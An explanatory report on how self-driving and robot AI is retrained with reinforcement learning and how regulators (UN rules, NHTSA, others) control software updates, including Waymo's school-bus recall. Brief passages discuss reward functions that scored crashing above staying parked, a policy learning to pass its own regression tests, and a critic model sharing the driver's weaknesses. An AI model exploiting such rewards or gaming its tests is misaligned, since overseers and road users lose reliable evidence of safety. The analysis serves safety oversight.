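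Engineers also use RL in simulation to teach humanoids to walk, and the robot's real body can differ from the simulated one, as it did in the Unitree H1 test described earlier. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and tested them in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits.

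### Driving models that start from human examples

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses RL as the final stage of training. The model first learns from recorded driving and from written explanations that link what the cameras show to a driving decision. RL then rewards better explanations, better planned paths, and agreement between the two. After RL, the explanations scored 45 per cent higher when graded by another AI model, and agreement between explanation and action rose by 37 per cent.

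Neither figure measures crashes. In simulation, the complete model left the road 35 per cent less often than a version that only predicted paths, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. NVIDIA also drove the model on city streets, where it produced a plan within 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving but does not show that the plans were good.

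The model that developers train may also differ from the one in the car. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* describes the 32-billion-parameter successor as a "teacher" from which developers can make compact models for the vehicle. This process, called distillation, trains a small network to imitate a large one. The imitation is imperfect, so the teacher's test results may not hold for the smaller network in the car.

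Marketing can make an ordinary software update sound like in-service learning. An NVIDIA executive promoting the company's software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA promised that every car would become "a living, learning machine". The executive attributed the improvement to "data and software", which fits new software releases better than a car that retrains itself while driving. The CLA also runs a conventional safety system in parallel with the AI that does the core driving.

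### Waymo's two loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is the clearest public description of release-cycle retraining. Waymo calls the software that drives the car the Driver. A separate evaluation system, the Critic, looks for bad driving. The Driver learns through two loops. In the inner loop, it practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real journeys, and Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and uses the simulator and the Critic to check the result. The new version reaches the road only after Waymo's safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk".

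The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo does not publish the reward or its weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the check that Knox and colleagues made on research projects, where a drive ending in a crash often scored higher than staying parked.

The car also has a validation layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks paths that risk a collision. It resembles the filters in the previous section, but Waymo's layer is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as RL. If Waymo retrains the layer along with the Driver, the argument that an unchanged filter protects against a changed policy no longer applies.

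Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". However, according to Waymo's 2025 account, the Driver, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model, a large general model that Waymo adapts to each job. Sharing a model is efficient, but it could give all three the same weakness. If the foundation model handles people on electric scooters badly, the simulator may generate too few realistic scooter riders, the Driver may learn to pass them too closely, and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Feedback from passengers and the public, records of real journeys and Waymo's human experts offer some protection because they do not depend wholly on the model.

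The company reported at the end of 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over well more than 100 million miles. If the comparison is fair, this is strong evidence about the fleet's past safety. But the fleet's software keeps changing, so the cars drove those miles under many versions, and only the most recent miles under the newest one.

### Robot arms that practise on the job

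Physical Intelligence has gone further in letting a robot learn from its own work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task and set it to work with a pair of fixed arms. Some attempts run unattended, while in others a human operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. People then mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that mark:

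$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeds} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it fails} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The robot loses a point for every step, so finishing sooner gives a higher total reward. A second network learns to predict the remaining reward from any moment, and the team uses it to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold. The policy trains on all the labeled actions. When deployed, the policy receives the "better" label and produces actions to match. The team always labels human corrections as "better", which assumes that the operators are competent.

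The reward expresses the penalty for failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$, as a number of time steps. The arms receive 50 commands a second. If each command counts as a step and $C_{\text{fail}}$ were 10,000 steps, a method that saves four seconds would gain 200 points per attempt, enough to offset roughly two extra failures per hundred attempts. Dropping a coffee filter counts as a failure, but brushing against somebody's hand carries no penalty unless the person marking the attempt counts it as one.

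Two rounds of 300 unassisted practice attempts raised the number of T-shirts and shorts the robots folded per hour by 50 per cent. On espresso and a wider range of laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved failures. In a stricter test, the robots left the shirt's collar facing up in 97 per cent of attempts after two rounds of 600 practice attempts. They also made espresso for 13 hours straight. These results measure productivity rather than safety. Even if nobody had been hurt in 600 attempts, that alone would rule out only injury rates above about one in 200.

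In box assembly, the first of two updates raised the robot's success rate but reduced its completions per hour. The second raised the success rate again and doubled completions per hour. Each update used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human help. A customer who checked only the success rate before installing the first update would not have known that it made the robot slower.

The robots gather the data, but their parameters do not change while they work. The team collects a batch, retrains and repeats, which is release-cycle retraining on a small scale. Amin and colleagues chose batches "out of convenience" and call real-time updating a promising direction. The separation between working and learning is therefore not a safety commitment here, though a regulator might want to rely on it. Each round also restarts from the original pre-trained model, to avoid drift, and trains it on more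 data. An engineer therefore cannot treat the new version as the previous one with a small patch.

### What an update costs in miles

The most direct way to show that a new version is safe is to drive it and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $r$ per mile and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is about $e^{-rn}$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

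After $n$ miles without a failure, a developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate per mile is below $3/n$. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the early 2010s. Showing that a car does better than that would take some 275 million miles without a death. Waymo says it drives "millions of miles a week". A fleet that drove 3.5 million miles a week would need 79 weeks, and would have to use the same version of the software throughout.

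Less serious events need far fewer miles, as the human crash rates that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite make clear:

| Human benchmark | Miles per event | Failure-free miles needed | Time at 3.5 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, San Francisco | 15,400 | 46,000 | 2 hours |
| Police-reported crash, United States | 515,000 | 1.5 million | 3 days |
| Death, at 1.09 per 100 million miles | 92 million | 275 million | 79 weeks |

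A large fleet will soon have a minor crash, so in practice a developer would compare numbers of crashes. Even for deaths, 275 million miles is optimistic, because a fleet twice as safe as the benchmark would still average 1.5 deaths over that distance, with only a 22 per cent chance of none. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, which would take 124 weeks.

If the company releases a new version every six weeks, each version drives 21 million miles before it is replaced. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the company can rule out only death rates above about 14 per 100 million miles, which is 13 times the benchmark. No version would pass this test, however safe it was. A regulator who insisted on it would in effect prohibit updates, including those that fix known faults. GigaFlow's training cost under $8,000, which suggests that retraining is cheap by comparison.

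### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Developers therefore argue that the new version behaves like the old one on most miles, so the old record still covers those miles and only the rest need testing. Suppose the behaviour differs on 1 per cent of miles, and the developer wants to show that the change adds no more than a tenth of the benchmark death rate. The death rate on the changed miles can then be up to ten times the benchmark, and showing that it is below that limit takes about 27.5 million of those miles without a death. The fleet would need 15 years to encounter that many on the road, but a simulator can generate them on demand. Waymo already simulates billions of miles.

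The saving is very large if the developer can find every place where the behaviour has changed and the simulator is accurate in those places, but both conditions are hard to meet.

To find the changes, engineers can replay logged drives by feeding old sensor recordings to the new software and comparing its plans with what the old software did. This works until the new version would have acted differently. After that, the recorded traffic does not react to the new version's actions, so a car that would have braked for the new manoeuvre continues as recorded. Replay also misses situations that only the new version would get into, such as the stand-offs that more assertive driving may create.

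In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that can take over from a recorded event and produce new camera and laser images as the scene changes, for example when a vehicle comes the wrong way. The reliability of the evidence then depends on how realistic the generated world is. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the autonomous-driving company Waabi claims a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, based on paired tests in simulation and reality. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that developers should have to prove realism before anyone relies on simulated results. She is right that proof should come first, though her company has an interest in the measure. A high average is also weak evidence about fatal crashes, which are so rare (one in 92 million miles at the benchmark rate)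 that a simulator could be wrong about every one of them without visibly changing the score.

Regression tests are a fixed collection of situations that every new version has to pass, often including past failures. They are good at catching known faults that return. They become less informative when the software is also trained on the same failures, because a pass may then show only that it has learned the test. Waymo trains on flagged events and uses its Critic to build evaluation sets, but its accounts do not specify whether it keeps the training events out of those sets.

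Testing each component separately can also miss faults. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, warn that upgrading one part of a robot can silently break a sequence of actions that depended on the old version. Suppose a delivery robot's planner keeps an extra half metre from pedestrians because the old camera software often overestimated distances. A new camera model removes the error and passes its own tests, but the robot now stops half a metre farther from people than it needs to. Qin and colleagues propose measuring how many task sequences still work after an upgrade and how often operators must return to the old version.

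A staged release puts the new version on a few vehicles first and expands if nothing goes wrong. If 5 per cent of the example fleet gets the update, those cars drive 175,000 miles a week. At San Francisco's human crash rate they would have about 11 crashes in that time. A version that crashed twice as often would have about 23, and the company would probably notice within a week. For police-reported crashes at the national rate, doubling the rate raises the expected weekly number from 0.34 to 0.68. The worse version would still have an even chance of a first week with no such crashes, and a doubled death rate could not be detected.

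A staged release can protect against gross faults, but it exposes some of the public to them. Any claim about deaths still depends on minor crashes being a good guide to fatal ones. That may hold for one version but not the next, because training responds most to the events that are most common in the data. For example, a policy that learns to avoid scrapes in car parks could reduce the total number of crashes while becoming slightly worse at handling rare high-speed encounters.

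## The United Nations rules for automated driving

Under the new United Nations rules, the manufacturer must argue how much of the existing safety evidence still applies to a new software version, and the authority decides whether to accept that argument. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes technical rules for road vehicles, voted for two closely matched texts on automated driving systems (ADS) on 24 June 2026. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also has to suit countries that use self-certification, such as the United States and Canada.

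Neither text sets a maximum crash rate. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). This approach suits software that keeps changing, but it leaves open how large a change has to be before it needs a new approval.

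### What "adopted" means

Regulation No. 185 was still a draft after the June vote, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. Under the 1958 treaty, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of that notice, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. It enters into force on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or announced that they will not begin applying it.

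Member countries have the right to opt out of UN regulations, so the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones puts it too strongly when it describes the regulations, in a summary on Mondaq, as binding rules that members must implement. Among countries that apply the regulation, an approval from one is valid in the others. Bennett Jones expects the European Union to make compliance a condition of sale for self-driving cars.

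The GTR falls under a separate 1998 treaty, and the vote itself establishes it. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member country should then start the process of adopting all or part of the GTR into national law, and must give written reasons if it decides that it cannot. Until a country finishes that process, the GTR does not bind manufacturers there. Canada held a consultation in spring 2026. China's delegate told the forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) about a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

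### The competent and careful driver

The general safety requirement is that the system perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that the draft GTR neither defines this driver nor specifies how a manufacturer would show that a system performs as well. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants strict and enforceable rules, makes almost the same complaint, so the requirement is probably unclear.

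The forum is preparing a guidance document, and one amendment to it, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a general concept. Under it, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and the guidance does not favor any one method. The choice of method can greatly change how much evidence a manufacturer needs. The American death rate used earlier, 1.09 per 100 million miles, includes deaths caused by drunk and exhausted drivers. If competent and careful drivers had half that rate, a manufacturer relying on road miles alone would need about 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Two manufacturers could choose different rates and both claim to meet the requirement.

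The Alliance also quotes the clause "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" and argues that no driving system can achieve this, because sensors get obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. The objection is only partly convincing, since a system does not necessarily cause a collision it cannot avoid. But somebody has to decide which collisions the system caused. Apple's researchers reviewed 187 simulated collisions and held their own driver responsible for five. Under the UN clause, such a review could determine whether a system complies.

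An absolute rule also fits poorly with RL, because RL's penalties and average-cost limits allow some collisions. A manufacturer therefore cannot cite the training objective as proof of compliance and has to rely on what the trained policy does in tests.

These objections concerned the draft of early 2026. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the last amendments to Regulation No. 185 before the vote. They mostly changed numbering and brackets, along with some details of fallback manoeuvres and data recording, and did not define a measure for the driver benchmark.

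### Management system and safety case

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which assigns responsibility for safety and sets out how staff find hazards, control them and record their decisions throughout the product's life. Auditors examine this system, and the obligations extend to suppliers. For a driving policy trained by RL, the safety management system should cover who may change the reward, where the training situations come from, and who can stop a release.

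Auditors may end up checking mainly that the paperwork exists. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes and summarises the forum's documents, describes proposals from July 2026 to change the guidance on this point. One, with the stated purpose of streamlining the text, would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of communication channels. Another would drop the expectation that staff actively develop their competence through structured training, and refer instead to the existence and maintenance of training plans. An auditor can quickly confirm that a training plan exists, but would learn little from that about whether the engineers would notice a badly designed reward.

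The manufacturer also needs a safety case for each ADS feature, such as motorway driving. Under type approval, the authority examines the case before sale. Under self-certification, it might not. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could then become "unreviewed self-attestations", and wants an agency or independent experts to check them. The Alliance prefers to keep such process rules out of vehicle safety standards. It argues that they regulate a company's internal work without setting a minimum level of performance, and that outside review remains a matter of judgement.

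The Alliance is right that a good process can produce a bad policy. A small change in training can noticeably alter behaviour, as it did with Siebinga and Abbink's two robots. This is a good reason to test the policy as well as audit the process, but not to drop the audit, because tests cannot cover everything either.

### Three kinds of testing

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the GTR proposal, requires virtual, track and real-world testing. A simulator can repeat a rare emergency thousands of times with small variations, but the results depend on how well it imitates roads, cars and people. On a track, testers can stage an emergency safely with the real car, though only a limited number of times. Tests on public roads expose the car to real traffic, but testers can't stage emergencies there.

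Combining virtual and track tests is more important with reinforcement learning, because developers often train and test in the same simulator. Suppose the simulated pedestrians always step back when a car edges forward. Training would then reward edging forward, and a virtual test would show no injuries. A track test with a stationary dummy would expose the fault.

The draft GTR would therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. The Alliance says these provisions extend to the qualifications of individual staff, which it considers far too prescriptive. It also complains that the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second complaint is more serious because manufacturers can hire qualified people, but without a benchmark they cannot know when they have finished testing.

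Authorities may have the same difficulty. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. It raises the question of whether to keep, change or remove the assessment chapter.

### Reports from the road

After sale, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. According to Bennett Jones, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain. The vehicle carries a data recorder for automated driving.

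The Alliance fears a large number of trivial reports. It argues that "medical attention" could include a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a tow truck may collect a car that has only a damaged sensor. Consumer Reports wants more information in each report and also wants the number of miles driven with the system engaged.

For software that changes every few weeks, the miles driven matter more than the threshold for an injury, but they are useful only if the manufacturer breaks them down by version. For example, if the old version had 12 crashes and the new one has had eight in half the miles, the new version has a crash rate a third higher despite having fewer crashes.

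### Learning in the vehicle

Bennett Jones paraphrases the framework's position on AI that learns in the vehicle in three ways. The heading is "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but beneath it Bennett Jones writes only that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the car and change how it drives. In the closing summary, an ADS "cannot rely on" such learning. The difference matters legally because a manufacturer that ignores a prohibition breaks the rule, whereas if it only departs from an assumption, the authority has to work out how the other requirements apply to a product the drafters did not have in mind.

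The drafting record favours the assumption. In December 2025, the European parts makers' association CLEPA and the international carmakers' association OICA submitted *ADS* (2025), subtitled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". "Statement" would be an odd name for a binding clause. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists the paper among the documents related to the draft GTR, and a GTR comes with a statement of technical rationale, which explains the requirements without adding any. The drafting group also listed "software parameter adaptation" among the requirements for future work, which it would have had less reason to do if the text already banned every form of it.

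The passage is therefore probably a statement of rationale and not a binding requirement. This is an inference from titles and work plans, and a numbered clause containing the word "shall" would disprove it. The effect of the industry paper is harder to establish. The paper reached a second revision, and GRVA approved an amended GTR draft in January 2026, but UNECE's register entry does not include the paper's wording, so the entry alone cannot show whether industry softened the statement or only clarified it.

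In countries with type approval, the distinction may make little practical difference. A car that rewrote its own driving software would soon be running a version that no authority had approved, and the rules on software updates cover that. The distinction could matter more under the GTR, because if a country took only the numbered requirements into its law, an assumption in the rationale would have no legal force there.

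Industry has not pushed for in-service learning in the forum. An early session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that GRVA delegates were discussing continuous learning in individual vehicles, as distinct from whole fleets, before May 2021. In 2022 the motoring federation FIA presented its *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, and OICA's expert agreed with its position on online learning, which was that new versions of AI software that matter to an approval need approval before deployment. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, added that developers should freeze and test such software first. OICA did question the FIA's preference for supervised learning, which the FIA called a conservative position. If adopted as a rule, that preference would have excluded RL even for a model that never changes after sale.

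### When a retrained model needs a new approval

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. It requires the manufacturer to operate a software update management system that an authority has certified. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the new software affects a type-approved system, and in particular whether it changes the characteristics that define that system or that the authority relied on in approving it. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. The identification number for the approved software then changes, so that an inspector can tell which version a car should have.

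This works well when an approval depends on a few measurable characteristics. If an update makes the headlamps brighter, an engineer can compare the new brightness with the approved figure. An update that only adds a new radio menu does not affect anything the authority approved.

A retrained driving model is much harder to classify. Every parameter in the network may have changed, but the test under Regulation No. 156 is whether the update affects the vehicle's approved characteristics, and for an ADS those rest largely on a long safety case. If the new model leaves cyclists 10 centimetres less room on average, the manufacturer has to decide whether that affects the safety case the authority accepted, and Regulation No. 156 gives no numerical threshold for deciding.

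The forum's own documents differ on when updated software needs new approval. OICA's 2022 statement implies that every new version of the relevant software needs it. An undated summary on GlobalAutoRegs describes a similar practice, in which retraining produces a new system version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) is more permissive. It recommends that AI updates "shall not significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification, which would allow insignificant modifications without it.

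The 2024 document is also only guidance, although it uses the word "shall". GRVA replaced "resolution" with "guidance document" in the title to reflect how mature the text was. In March 2024 Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse the document yet, since it would change as the technology did, but the forum adopted it that June.

American officials noticed the same gap in the draft GTR. AAMVA (2026), the association of the state and provincial agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, asked NHTSA to clarify how manufacturers should manage updates to a system or changes to its operational design domain. The drafting group now lists "system updates and thresholds" for the second phase of its work.

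Setting a threshold is hard because small changes add up. Suppose a manufacturer may release an update without new approval if it raises the collision rate in a fixed set of simulated situations by no more than 2 per cent compared with the previous version. After ten updates that each use the whole allowance, the rate is 1.02¹⁰ times the original, or about 22 per cent higher than that of the version the authority approved. Comparing each update with the approved version instead would prevent this. But it wouldn't catch a model that had fewer common collisions and more of the rare, fatal ones, so one number is unlikely to be enough.

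### Is release-cycle retraining enough?

The usual argument for excluding in-service learning is that an authority cannot approve behaviour that does not exist yet. Learning separately in each car would also weaken the statistical evidence of safety. Thousands of cars in a fleet can run the same software, so their miles can be added together, but a car that learned separately would have only its own record. To show that it beats the average American driver on police-reported crashes, a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would need 30 years without one, and 5,500 years to do the same for deaths, with no further learning during either period.

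The objection to fixed software is that it cannot adapt. If a city opens an unusual tram crossing, a car with a frozen model may keep hesitating there until the next release, whereas a car that learned in service might improve within days. The problem is worst where conditions are local or change quickly, because a release that improves average performance across a fleet may do little for one street.

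Supporters of release-cycle retraining can reply that the fleet still learns, and that every car gets the tested correction, including cars that have never encountered the crossing. Until the correction is released, the manufacturer can remove the crossing from the operational design domain, whereas a car that learns by RL on the spot has to make some of its mistakes among the trams.

This reply is convincing for most purposes, provided that releases are quick. Suppose a known fault causes one serious crash in every 10 million miles, and the fleet drives 3.5 million miles a week. If the corrected model waits 12 weeks for approval, the fleet drives 42 million miles with the fault, and the expected number of serious crashes is about four. With a two-week wait, it is 0.7. Requiring full approval for every retrained model would therefore strengthen the case for in-service learning.

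A bad update reaches every car in the fleet, whereas a car that learns something bad by itself endangers only the people around it. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers keep an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Releasing updates in stages would reduce the danger further, at least for faults that show up early.

A car's behaviour can change while its parameters stay the same, which is a more awkward problem for any ban. Some models adjust to what they have recently observed, and engineers can change the driving style of Apple's simulated driver by editing one of its inputs. A ban on changing parameters would cover neither case. A ban on learning that alters behaviour might cover the first, along with many harmless adjustments, such as braking earlier after the car detects a slippery road.

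The drafting group's list includes "software parameter adaptation", which could cover anything from a brake setting that compensates for wear to the weights of a neural network. The group will have to define the term before it can write rules for it. A sensible definition would separate adjustments whose full range the manufacturer tested before approval, such as wear compensation between two known limits, from open-ended learning.

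### End-to-end systems

Japan has asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the driving task from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan's October 2026 paper says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on high-definition maps. The paper also raises concerns that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

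In a modular system, engineers can write a requirement for each part, as SMIRK's developers did for its pedestrian detector. An end-to-end model may have no separate detector for such a requirement to apply to. If engineers change only the route planner of a modular car, they can also argue that the tests of its pedestrian detector still hold. If they retrain an end-to-end model, they have to show that the car's handling of pedestrians has not changed.

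On the other hand, an end-to-end system has to be tested on its driving, which makes it harder for a car to pass every component test and still drive badly. The UN rules focus on driving behaviour, so they may suit these systems better than older rules that prescribe how each function must work. Modular cars also contain large neural networks, and a detector's failure to spot a skateboarder can be just as hard to explain as an end-to-end system's error.

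Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments. Special requirements would be hard to reconcile with the second phase's terms of reference, which require the rules to be performance-based and technology-neutral. The rules could instead apply the same requirement to every ADS, for instance by obliging manufacturers to use recorded data to reproduce what their software did in a crash.

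### The Dutch proposal to approve the process

In a presentation of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Manufacturers would need approved procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring the results. Authorities would then not have to test the AI in each product or approve each model update.

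This would get corrections to the road sooner, a considerable advantage given the harm of waiting. It would also give approval authorities a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a working group on the subject, points out that manufacturers already present such vehicles, while authorities have no such frame of reference.

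That gap is also the main weakness of the Dutch idea, which depends on audits that authorities do not yet know how to perform. Even a competent auditor would learn how a company decides whether to release a model, but might never examine the model itself. Physical Intelligence's first box-assembly update, for example, slowed the robot, and it took measurements of the new policy to show this. If authorities stop approving each update, they need another limit, such as a fixed set of tests that every version must pass or the right to block a release. Without one, the Dutch proposal would be hard to reconcile with the forum's advice that significant changes to certified functions need renewed certification.

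A British paper discusses whether an ADS could be approved as a separate technical unit. A supplier could then sell the approved system to several carmakers, and authorities would not have to repeat the same assessment for each car. But according to the paper, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility might be unclear. If a supplier retrained the model, the carmaker would have to show that it still worked with that car's brakes and sensors, perhaps without knowing what had changed.

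None of these proposals is close to becoming a rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the second-phase group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague in December 2026, with end-to-end systems and the assessment of the competent and careful driver on the agenda. A request for authorisation on GlobalAutoRegs proposes at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. A manufacturer that releases a new model every six weeks would release about 20 versions between the first meeting and the final drafts, some of them in countries where Regulation No. 185 may already be in force.

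## Control of software changes after approval in the United States, China and Britain

A company in the United States can release new driving software without prior federal approval. China requires approval for some updates, and a British law of 2024 makes one company responsible for keeping each self-driving vehicle safe for as long as it is in use. The American approach has the longest public record, which includes a fault that one update introduced and a second did not fully remove.

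### Self-certification and federal powers

American manufacturers self-certify their vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and windscreen wipers. None specifies how an ADS must drive, so no federal standard applies to an update that changes only the driving. The administration was still developing requirements for behaviour on the road in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Some states add their own controls. California, for example, requires several permits before a robotaxi service can start, according to the law firm Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

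After release, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, and it investigates suspected defects. A company must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if the vehicles comply with every standard. A robotaxi company may not need to bring its cars to a garage for a recall, because it owns them and can send them corrected software.

On 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near a school that day. It filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). The agency wants to renew the reporting order for three years with lighter requirements, which it argues would reduce the burden on companies and focus reporting on safety-critical information (NHTSA, 2026).

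Crash reports can't reveal a dangerous habit that has not yet caused a crash. NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses after a media report about a single incident with no collision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) then asked Waymo for much of what an engineer would need to trace the behaviour through successive versions, including the software version in every incident, the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, and a description of every relevant change since March 2020, with the reason for it. It also asked about relevant changes that might reach the cars in the next 120 days, enough time for two or three releases if a company updates its software every six weeks.

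A company that does not answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can therefore obtain a detailed history of the software, but only once it has a reason to request it.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the agency of a defect.

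Waymo's software already had a feature to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

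Qin and colleagues' warning about upgrading one part of a robot applies here, because a test of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement. Waymo did not report whether the change involved retraining or RL, so the case is evidence about updates to complex driving software in general, but the difficulty is at least as great for a retrained model.

The dates below come from Waymo's report, the federal accident investigators and NHTSA's correspondence.

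| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it: the first known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether a fix exists |
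| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software when Waymo filed. The filing therefore put the fix on the public record but did not let NHTSA check it before release. On 24 November, a week after installation finished, NHTSA's defects office was still asking Waymo whether it had developed a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether its cars had stopped operating at school times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

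Waymo corrected the software eight weeks after the first known event. That is fast compared with a mechanical recall, but the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025). It could have driven up to 18 million miles with the fault between mid-September and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

### How to tell whether the fix worked

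The fix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for an active school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo reported "successful validation" before it installed the fix and other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses. The recall report does not describe the tests or specify the highest failure rate at which the new version would still pass.

Cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records that five other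 vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

This time the car did better by stopping and asking for help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. The November fix dealt with what a car should do once it knows that a school bus is loading, but this car was unsure whether the signals were active. A company could therefore correct the original fault completely and still have this one. NHTSA had defined the system under investigation to include equipment and data outside the vehicle, so its inquiry can cover remote assistance as well as the driving software.

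The United Nations group may have to address the same gap. A British paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises the possibility of requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support does not arrive. A wrong answer from a remote assistant is harder to handle, because the car has no obvious indication that it is wrong. A stricter rule could require the car to remain stopped while it still detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says.

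In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. This proves that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. For example, if there had been 12 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 13 in the 39 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by three-quarters.

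Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Its 12 earlier citations came in just over seven weeks, or about 1.6 a week. By the calculation used for failure-free miles, about 18 school weeks without a citation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen by nine-tenths. If schools closed for 11 weeks in summer, roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the new query, which is long enough to show such a fall.

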